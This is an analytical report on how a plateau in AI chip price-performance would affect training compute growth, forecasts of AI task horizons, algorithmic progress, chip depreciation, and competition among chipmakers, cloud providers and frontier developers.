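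Slower growth therefore seems most likely to start around 2028, after developers have moved most of their work to the short number formats that Rubin already supports. Progress would plateau across all kinds of AI work only if design, memory and prices all stopped improving at the same time for a whole generation. Feynman will be the first test of whether growth is slowing. If it arrives two years after Rubin and does twice as many 8-bit operations per dollar as Rubin at its actual selling price, growth will have continued at about 41% a year. If it does only 1.3 to 1.4 times as many, the slowdown will have begun.

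## How much would a hardware plateau slow AI progress?

If developers keep raising their spending at the recent pace, a plateau in price-performance would remove about a quarter of the growth in training compute, the number of operations they use to train their largest models. If spending levels off, a plateau would remove all of that growth. The effect of either loss on AI progress is less certain, because researchers disagree about the extent to which better methods depend on more compute.

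### Where the growth in compute comes from

A developer can get more compute by spending more or by getting more for each dollar, so

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. Price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year, so spending must have grown about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

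Since the two factors multiply, we have to compare their contributions in logarithms:

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5 = 0.40 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 25%

Across the interval of 4- to 6-fold, hardware's share of the growth is between 22% and 29%. For a developer that always trains at 16 bits, the share would be 16% to 21%, because price-performance at 16 bits grew only 30% to 40% a year.

Without hardware progress, training compute would grow 3.4-fold a year and double every 6.9 months instead of every 5.2. If growth in price-performance slowed to 15% or 20% a year, compute would still grow about 4-fold a year.

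The 5-fold trend may already be out of date, though. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The previous section's rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra was only 30% higher, so the largest runs may have grown much less than 5-fold in the past year.

### When spending stops rising

The next table shows how training compute would grow at three rates of spending, with price-performance either improving by 49% a year or not at all.

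| Growth in spending per year | Compute per year, chips improving | Compute per year, plateau | Compute after five years, chips improving | Compute after five years, plateau | Hardware's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 5.0-fold | 3.4-fold | 3,100-fold | 430-fold | 25% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 56-fold | 7.6-fold | 50% |
| None | 1.5-fold | None | 7.3-fold | None | 100% |

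Over five years, a developer loses the same factor of 7.3 to a plateau in every row, but how quickly the developer can make up for it by spending more varies. It takes about 20 months if spending grows 3.4-fold a year, and almost five years if spending grows 1.5-fold a year.

The AI industry as a whole is already closer to the middle row. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $15.5 billion of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2023, $38.5 billion a year later and $60.1 billion a year after that. Spending grew 2.5-fold in 2024 and 1.6-fold in 2025. The computing power bought per dollar rose 1.8-fold in 2025, so better hardware supplied more than half of that year's growth in the computing power sold. This gain was unusually large because buyers were switching to Blackwell. Over a longer period, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.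 It would have grown only 1.7-fold a year if price-performance had not improved by 49% annually.

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips partly because the leading developers have taken a growing share of that supply. If a developer uses 5% of all new computing power, and its needs grow 5-fold a year while the supply grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year and reaches 40% after three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once the top developers use most of the supply, their compute can only grow as fast as the total. Hardware's share of the growth in training compute would then rise from a quarter towards a half. To keep up the old pace, the whole industry would have to expand faster, although its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

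### Power, construction and longer training runs

Spending more can't immediately make up for a stall in chip improvement, because extra chips need extra power and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Suppose price-performance and energy efficiency both stall just as a developer is about to fill a new site, and the developer had expected chips to improve by 49% a year. By the time it could finish another site, its planned computing power would be 2.3 times what it actually had (1.49^2.1), however much it spent.

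A stall in efficiency would also make rapid growth in spending harder to sustain. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, a developer that increased the computing power of one such site 3.4-fold every year would need about 11 gigawatts there after two years. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the computing power of the largest site will have grown about 2.2-fold a year. Developers can split a training run between several sites, but they still need power for all of them.

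Some of the growth in training compute has come from running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training runs are getting about 1.4 times longer each year and would last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI considers runs longer than a year unlikely, because methods and chips would improve while the model was still training. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and a hardware plateau would reduce that to 2.4-fold.

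### From compute to time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures their abilities by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that this growth is proportional to the growth in compute. Their argument uses four quantities: the horizon *Y*, the training compute *C*, the compute *E* that researchers use for experiments, and a multiplier *A* for better methods. If better methods let a developer reach the same result with a third of the compute, *A* has tripled. The growth rates below are logarithmic, so they add.

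1. The horizon depends only on *A* × *C*, known as effective compute. If 1% more effective compute makes the horizon *s*% longer, then growth of *Y* = *s* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*).
2. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, at a speed proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ. A large λ means that extra experiments help a lot. A large β means that each improvement is much harder to find than the last.
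3. Dividing by *A* gives its growth rate, which is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. This rate stays constant only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, so growth of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth of *E*.
4. If developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate *g*, and growth of *Y* = *s* × (1 + λ ÷ β) × *g*.

Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so *s* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put *s* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. Multiplying 0.45 by 1.95 gives about 0.9, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as compute, as it did at OpenAI.

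To test whether *s* is constant, the researchers used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share methods but differ in size, so any difference in horizon should come from compute. If *s* is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data, and 95% after correcting for small models trained on more data than was efficient for their size.

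This is decent support, but it covers only two model families, and the researchers estimated Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. The lines also flattened slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less, and a slowdown would delay progress more than the main forecast suggests.

For that forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. Models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability the delay is longer, at seven years, because models would reach that level later and more of their progress would come after compute growth slows. Allowing for the flattening lengthens the delay for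 one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

These delays come from slower spending alone. The researchers converted OpenAI's spending into operations by assuming that operations per dollar would keep growing at the 2018–2025 rate. A hardware plateau would therefore push the dates back further, with most of the extra delay coming after 2028, when spending could no longer make up for the plateau.

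### Updating the forecast for 2026

The length of tasks that AI models could complete grew faster than expected in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts Claude Opus 4.5's limit at tasks of about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Its author had forecast 24 hours but soon thought that was too low.

Suppose, then, that the best model has a horizon of 20 hours at the end of 2026, and that horizons double every four months while training compute grows 5-fold a year. One month of work, or 160 hours, is three doublings away. If a plateau removes a quarter of the growth in compute, the doubling time becomes

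4 ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 5.3 months

The next table applies the same reasoning to the three rates of spending.

| Growth in spending per year | Doubling time, chips improving | Doubling time, plateau | Wait for one-month tasks, chips improving | Wait for one-month tasks, plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 4 months | 5.3 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 1.5-fold | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months | 48 months |
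| None | 16 months | No steady growth | 48 months | No date |

A plateau would delay AI's ability to do one-month tasks by four months if spending keeps growing quickly, but by two years if spending grows only 1.5-fold. The dates depend on the assumed starting point and doubling time, so the differences between the columns are more informative.

If the four-month doubling time is right, models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability by the end of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 projections begins. The four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues calculated for those tasks would disappear, and the slowdown would instead affect longer tasks and higher reliability.

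Spending hasn't slowed yet either. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, a plateau would remove about 22% of Anthropic's growth in compute and 27% of OpenAI's. So the figure of a quarter also holds for the two companies' total compute spending, which includes running models for customers.

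The loss looks smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At that slope, a 49% annual improvement in hardware directly adds 6.5 × 0.40 = 2.6 of the 14 points that the best score has gained each year since late 2024. But the slope looks too steep. It implies that 5-fold annual growth in compute adds 10.5 points a year, whereas models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year from compute and better methods together. If all 6 points had come from compute, better hardware would account for about 1.5. A plateau would therefore directly slow the index's growth by between a tenth and a fifth, plus any indirect loss from slower progress in methods.

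### Do better methods depend on more compute?

The size of that indirect loss depends on algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same computation produce a more capable model. Researchers usually measure it as the yearly reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year from their horizon data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind the ECI, gives 4- to 8-fold, depending on the model family and the method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of such estimates from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest central estimate of the four, but it measures how much less compute later models need to match a level that others have already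 reached, which may be easier than advancing the frontier.

Suppose algorithmic progress continued at the same rate whatever happened to compute. Hardware would then be a smaller part of the growth in effective compute:

loss from a plateau = ln 1.49 ÷ (ln 5 + ln of yearly algorithmic progress)

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute lost in a plateau |
|---|---|---|
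| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 14% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 8-fold | 11–13% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10% |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7% |

On this assumption, a doubling time of four months would become 4.3 to 4.7 months instead of 5.3. Even if methods didn't depend on compute at all, a plateau would still slow progress somewhat, because algorithmic progress multiplies whatever compute a developer has.

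Some evidence suggests that methods depend on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more training it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient at small scale, whereas an earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

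Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most important algorithmic changes save more compute the more a developer uses. They compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's review. A developer that trains ever larger Transformers therefore appears to make steady algorithmic progress compared with an LSTM, even if nobody has invented anything new. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which both work better at scale, made up 88% of that gain when measured in logarithms.

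Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that much of this apparent progress wouldn't have happened without added compute. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a lack of compute can keep researchers from discovering good ideas, because an improvement that matters at large scale may look modest in a small experiment.

However, the researchers trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated by five orders of magnitude or more, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. They also ran no experiments on data and left out recent training methods. In its review, Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than methods that improve with scale. Developers may be able to keep improving their data with little extra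 training compute, although generating synthetic data also uses compute.

Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they had the compute to do large runs. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lasting shortage of compute would give researchers a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. This seems plausible for a plateau that lasts many years, but it would help less in the first year or two, while researchers are still looking for those methods.

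### Could AI researchers make up for better chips?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. If researchers matter too, and developers keep hiring at the same pace, halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research themselves would make a bigger difference, because they could increase the number and quality of researchers much faster than any company can by hiring.

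Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would make progress accelerate without any growth in compute or staff. Better methods make models more capable, and more capable models find better methods. For each round to be bigger than the last, the product of three quantities has to exceed one: how much algorithmic progress research effort brings, how much a one-point gain in the ECI raises research effort, and how many points the index gains from better methods. They put the return on research effort at 1 and use the slope of 6.5 for the gain in points, so the condition is

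1 × (increase in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers estimated that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the loop appears too weak to sustain itself for now.

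But the return of 1 assumes that algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year. With Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold and the same growth in research effort, the return would be ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. The two estimates of algorithmic progress therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Two of the co-authors write in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

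Observing how fast AI improves won't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a simple model that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that the self-improvement loop can become strong enough for progress to feed on itself before anyone sees an acceleration. The paper calls this threshold a reproduction number, as in an epidemic.

If the loop did sustain itself, a hardware plateau would matter much less. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI doing all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and finds that growth becomes explosive within six years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that friction increases as developers add agents and compute, so progress looks closer to linear.

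Experiments with current agents support the more cautious view. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers continued to produce improvements. However, the study covered only one optimisation task, and newer agents may do better.

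AI agents that do research also need chips. A chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher there using about $600 of AI a day by late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. That is $150,000 a year over 250 working days. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Testing the agents' ideas takes compute too. In 2024, experiments and other development work used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute, and final training runs used only 10%. In a plateau, better chips would no longer lower the cost of running the agents or their experiments.

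AI could still get cheaper through better software, and chips may keep improving for inference after they stop improving for training. Per dollar, Rubin already does less 16-bit arithmetic than the GB200 but produces more text. If AI agents do a growing share of AI research, gains in inference could partly make up for a plateau in training.

### If research compute has diminishing returns

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the period between an AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress is faster when the current AI is more capable, since better models speed up research. The pace also rises with the square root of the compute used for research, so four times the compute doubles the pace. Gan assumes this research elasticity of one half rather than estimating it. Gan also assumes that compute doubles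 every six months, or 4-fold a year, and sets the whole period at 18 months.

Gan's paper is about agreements to pause AI, but its equations also apply to a hardware plateau. If hardware improvement contributes a factor of 1.49 to the 4-fold annual growth in compute, a plateau would reduce that growth to 2.7-fold a year. The 18 months would then become about 20, or about 32 if compute stopped growing altogether.

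Changing the elasticity affects the result for a complete halt in compute growth much more than the result for a plateau. If the elasticity is one, and the model is adjusted so that the period still lasts 18 months at full growth, a plateau would extend it to about 22 months and a complete halt to about 61.

Gan's results differ from those of Whitfill and colleagues because better AI speeds up research in Gan's model even when compute stays the same. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, steady progress requires steady growth in compute, so progress fades if that growth ends. Whether a long plateau would cause a delay of months or a lasting slowdown depends largely on which model is closer to the truth. If spending keeps rising during the plateau, the delay is moderate in both models.

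### Why progress sped up after price-performance had been flat

Recent history provides a partial test. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024. Growth in the ECI rose from 6 points a year to 14 after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Buyers made up for the lack of better value by spending more. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $26.9 billion in mid-2024, a roughly 7-fold increase in five quarters. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew by a slightly larger factor. Developers therefore had far more compute during the flat period.

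However, more compute doesn't explain why the pace of progress more than doubled. If capability grew strictly in proportion to compute, as it does in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, growth in training compute would have had to speed up just as much, from 5-fold a year to about 40-fold. Epoch AI finds no such jump. It links the faster gains to reasoning models (Epoch AI, 2026), and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to them was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. At 49% a year, price-performance would take almost six years to improve tenfold. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, though, so developers got part of this gain by shifting compute from training to inference.

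The timing also makes this a weak test of how much cheaper chips contribute, because developers release models well after they buy the hardware. A flat period in 2023 and early 2024 could have held back models released in 2025 or 2026. If it did, other gains were large enough to hide the effect, since the index kept rising by 14 points a year.

A plateau later this decade would start from much higher spending. Buyers could increase their purchases 7-fold in 2023 and 2024 because they started from less than $4 billion a quarter. By the end of 2025 they were spending $60 billion a quarter, and another 7-fold rise would take spending on chips alone to about $1.7 trillion a year.

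## Would a plateau concentrate the AI industry or open it up?

A plateau would probably make chip design more competitive and cloud computing less competitive. For the companies that develop the most capable models, the effect on competition depends on whether the leaders spend more or accept slower growth in compute. These predictions are based on how each market works, because all the recent evidence dates from years when chips were still improving quickly.

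### Chip design: catching a target that stands still

A rival to Nvidia has to compete with whatever Nvidia is selling when the rival's design is ready. Suppose the rival is two years behind and price-performance improves by 49% a year. At the same profit margin, its chip does 45% as much per dollar as Nvidia's (1 ÷ 1.49²). If Nvidia's chips then stop improving and the rival's keep improving at the same rate, the rival catches up in two years.

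Software for rival chips could also catch up with Nvidia's. Programmers have written far more kernels for Nvidia's chips than for any others. If architectures changed less often, programmers would have time to write equally good kernels for chips from AMD, Google or Amazon. Customers could then switch more easily, and Nvidia would find it harder to charge about four times its production cost.

Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, studied an earlier version of this contest, between ordinary processors and specialised chips such as GPUs. A specialised chip is faster but expensive to design, so it pays off only if its owner needs many copies or can use it for a long time. If it starts out twice as fast as an ordinary processor, the processor catches up in less than two years when it improves by 48% a year, but takes nine years when it improves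 by 8%. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that this slowdown cut the number of chips needed to justify a design from about 1,000,000 to 81,000 for a twofold speed-up, and from 83,000 to 15,000 for a hundredfold one.

In AI, Nvidia's GPUs are now the general-purpose option, and companies can design more specialized chips for their own models. By the same reasoning, a plateau in GPUs would let smaller companies justify their own designs. The largest companies don't need a plateau to justify theirs. Google shipped an estimated 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would pass even the threshold of a million within months.

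Thompson and Spanuth expect users whose calculations don't suit specialised chips, or who need too few of them, to be stuck in a "slow lane". A plateau could also leave many chip designers competing for space in the same few factories. The number of companies with a leading-edge chip factory fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to 4 by 2014–2016, because factory costs grew faster than chip sales.

### Nvidia's share and Google's sales to outsiders

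Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 imply that Nvidia received about 80% of all spending on AI chips and supplied about 73% of the computing power sold. Two years earlier it had at least 87% of the spending and 80% of the computing power. Rivals therefore gained market share without a plateau, during a period when the performance per dollar of Nvidia's best-selling chip nearly tripled. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a 98% share for Nvidia in early 2024, but that figure covers only data-centre GPUs and so leaves out TPUs and Trainium.

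Google is the strongest challenger. It first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to Network World's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. In October it announced that Oracle would offer them too, and by November its accelerator business had almost 100 customers (AktienCheck's *Alphabet Aktie*). Anthropic is buying TPUs worth tens of billions of dollars.

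Forecasts of these sales for 2027 range from TD Cowen's $62.5 billion to Wells Fargo's $99 billion, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Google* (2026). Morgan Stanley estimates TPU-related revenue at $84 billion, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*. Even the highest forecast is less than the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in during a single quarter of 2026.

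How much buyers gain from this competition depends on Google's margin. Epoch AI puts the TPU v6e's performance per dollar at 5.88 times the H100's when the TPU is priced at Google's cost. At a gross margin of 30%, which Morgan Stanley expects on TPU sales, the figure would be about 4.1. At Nvidia's margin of about 75%, it would be only 1.5, below the 1.76 for Nvidia's GB200. In *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow*, an investment officer at Check Capital told Reuters that he saw no reason for Google's margins to be much different from Nvidia's. If he is right, a second seller alone won't make chips much cheaper.

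Nvidia could also cut its prices a lot. If it sold the GB200 at production cost, the chip would score about 7, higher than the TPU v6e. So if a plateau led to a price war, buyers would pay less, but Nvidia might still be the largest seller afterwards.

Only a few companies could take part in such a contest. Google has to pay for TPU systems well before its customers pay Google, and the free cash flow of its parent, Alphabet, was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Google also keeps most of its TPUs. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said its own frontier models come first when it allocates TPUs, so an AI developer that switches from Nvidia to Google then depends on a direct competitor for its chips.

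### Chinese chipmakers as a test

Chinese companies are already trying to catch up with Nvidia. American export controls help them by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China, which protects Huawei and its Chinese rivals at home. But the controls also cut them off from TSMC's newest processes and from foreign HBM.

For Chinese buyers, the controls were worse than a plateau, because the best chip they could legally buy became weaker. They still spent about $18.5 billion on that chip, Nvidia's deliberately weakened H20, between the start of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. The H20 had fast memory and ran Nvidia's software. Its sales suggest that Chinese alternatives were too scarce or too hard to use to replace it.

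Nvidia has since lost most of this market. It shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, and its forecast for the next quarter assumes no Chinese sales of data-centre processors, according to Observer. The loss is only weak evidence that Chinese chips have caught up, because government restrictions have kept Nvidia's newer products out.

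Huawei's published chip speeds are far behind Nvidia's. Its Ascend 910C does about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly 80% as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The next table compares 8-bit speeds, with those for Huawei's later chips taken from the roadmap it presented in September 2025.

| Chip | Year | 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2,000 trillion |
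| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 5,000 trillion |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 trillion |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | Planned for 2026 | 1,000 trillion |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Planned for 2027 | 2,000 trillion |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Planned for 2028 | 4,000 trillion |

Huawei planned to double the speed of its chips every year, but its 2028 chip would still be slower than Nvidia's from 2024. Nvidia's chips improved 3.5-fold from the GB200 to Rubin in about a year and three-quarters. Doubling every year would give Huawei a 3.4-fold improvement in that time, so it would never catch up at those rates. If Nvidia stopped at Rubin and Huawei kept doubling, Huawei would catch up around the start of 2031.

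Whether Huawei could keep improving its chips depends on what caused the plateau. If wafers on new process nodes became too expensive, TSMC's customers would stop advancing, but Chinese manufacturers could still advance to the nodes TSMC already uses. If memory were the obstacle, the plateau would affect Huawei as well. Huawei can also make up for slower chips by linking more of them, though this uses more electricity, so single-chip speeds exaggerate its disadvantage.

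### What a plateau does to the value of an old chip

A chip's economic life, meaning how long it is worth running, may be shorter than its physical life. Darden's business school teaching case *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate* asks whether a chip that works for ten years can become economically obsolete in two. The answer depends largely on how fast new chips improve.

An owner who writes off a $40,000 chip evenly counts a cost of about $13,300 a year over three years, or about $6,700 a year over six. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, a dollar buys 1.49³, or 3.3 times, as much computing after three years, so the owner could replace the old chip's work for about $12,100. In a plateau, a dollar buys no more computing than before, so the owner has little reason to replace a chip that still works.

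The next table compares two owners who each have one chip at a time. The first replaces it every three years with a better chip at the same price. The second faces a plateau and replaces it every six years. One unit of computing is what the original chip does in a year. The costs exclude electricity.

| | Chips improve 49% a year | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chip per year | $13,300 | $6,700 |
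| Cost per unit of computing, years 1–6 | $6,200 | $6,700 |
| Cost per unit of computing, years 7–12 | $570 | $6,700 |

The chip's longer life makes up for almost all the lost improvement over the first six years, but for very little after that, because its lifespan can't double again.

### The dispute over write-offs

In 2025 people began to argue publicly about how long companies should assume chips last in their accounts. Many large technology companies had lengthened the assumed lives of their servers between 2020 and 2024, according to the National Law Review. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate again, to 5.5 years.

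In November, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, called such extensions "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" (Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate*). He argued that Nvidia's product cycle lasts two to three years and that owners should write the chips off over a similar period. He estimated that the big cloud companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they actually use them.

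The choice of depreciation period moves profits from one year to another without changing how much cash a company has. With a six-year life instead of a three-year one, the owner of the $40,000 chip reports about $6,700 more profit in each of the first three years and $6,700 less in each of the next three. Investors can still be misled if they assume the early profits will last.

Burry's side has a precedent in Bitcoin mining. *Depreciation* (dshr, 2025) points out that mining machines had an economic life of about 16 months, because more efficient ones kept arriving, while their owners wrote them off over five years. But miners compete for a fixed number of new coins, so each new machine takes income from the old ones. Demand for AI computing has grown, so old and new chips can earn money at the same time.

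A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) put the economic life of a GPU at only one or two years, partly because Nvidia now releases a new product every year. Chips improve more slowly than that schedule suggests, since every other release is only a refresh.

Resale prices seem to support a short life for chips. The V100, which once cost about $10,000, later sold for a few hundred dollars. The blog Neural Foundry objects that a chip can be more useful than its resale price suggests, because a company with enough demand can keep running it on easier work. Rising rents for old chips in 2026 supported Nvidia's side, though the cause was a shortage rather than a plateau. The dispute may matter less if chips earn back their price quickly. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, said in September that its AI servers recover their cost in less than two years, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

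Anyone who defends a six-year depreciation period is partly betting that hardware progress will slow. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, Burry's objection will become more convincing once the shortage ends. In a plateau, six years would be a reasonable depreciation period for a chip that lasts that long.

### Cloud computing: old chips protect their owners

If old chips keep their value, companies that already own many of them are harder to challenge. Suppose a cloud company has spent $10 billion a year on chips that last six years, and a newcomer wants to match its computing power.

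| How long the cloud company has been buying | Newcomer's cost, chips improving 49% a year | Newcomer's cost, plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $14 billion | $30 billion |
| 6 years | $19 billion | $60 billion |

When chips improve at this rate, the newcomer can catch up by spending at most about two years of the established company's budget (1 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2.04), however long that company has been buying. In a plateau, the cost of catching up keeps rising for as long as the old chips work.

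This advantage is smaller while spending is growing quickly. If the established company doubles its spending every year, all the chips it has ever bought cost less than twice what it spent in the latest year. A plateau would therefore protect existing cloud companies most once their spending had levelled off.

Smaller companies would also benefit, because they could buy used chips without falling behind, and early access to a new generation would no longer matter much. Lenders might also offer them better terms, because chips that hold their value are better security for a loan. But used chips would be more expensive for the same reason. A three-year-old chip with half its life left would be worth around $20,000 in a plateau. If chips improve by 49% a year, it can't sell for more than $12,100, because that is what the same computing power costs new.

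Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated even without a plateau. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, three quarters of it in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* To compare chips, Epoch AI converts each one to an equivalent number of H100s based on its 8-bit speed. Its estimates don't cover every owner.

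These companies can also outspend almost anyone. Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026, according to Tunguz, and Alphabet between $195 billion and $205 billion (DonanımHaber's *Google'ın TPU satışları hızla büyüyor*). OpenAI and Anthropic have depended almost entirely on the five for computing power, as Epoch AI notes, although both have shown interest in owning more of it.

Nvidia has reason to want more cloud companies. Its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI, and several of them design competing chips. Nvidia therefore helps to finance smaller buyers. Observer reports that by October 2026 it had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations. Up to $105 billion of that was for one campus in Ohio, where OpenAI plans to lease space for Nvidia hardware. Nvidia had another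 $32 billion of agreements with specialist AI cloud companies, conditional on their finding financing and getting their equipment running. It had not had to pay out on any guarantee.

A plateau in chips could weaken this support. If rivals caught up and its margin fell, Nvidia would have less money to finance small cloud companies, and the five largest could gain share. More competition in chip design could therefore reduce competition in cloud computing. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, noted that Nvidia was giving preferential access to new clouds such as CoreWeave. They thought this made the cloud market more competitive but shifted power to Nvidia.

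### Frontier models: how many developers can the market support?

Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model is expensive but serving each extra customer costs little, so a company with more customers has a lower average cost per customer. They expect intense competition in less capable models, which are cheaper to train and which more engineers know how to build.

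A plateau would raise the cost of staying at the frontier. If developers together earn $60 billion a year before training costs, and each must spend $10 billion a year to keep up, the market can support six of them. In a plateau, maintaining the old growth in compute would raise training costs by an extra 49% each year. If earnings and training costs would otherwise have grown at the same rate, training would cost 2.2 times as much relative to earnings after two years, and the market could support only two developers.

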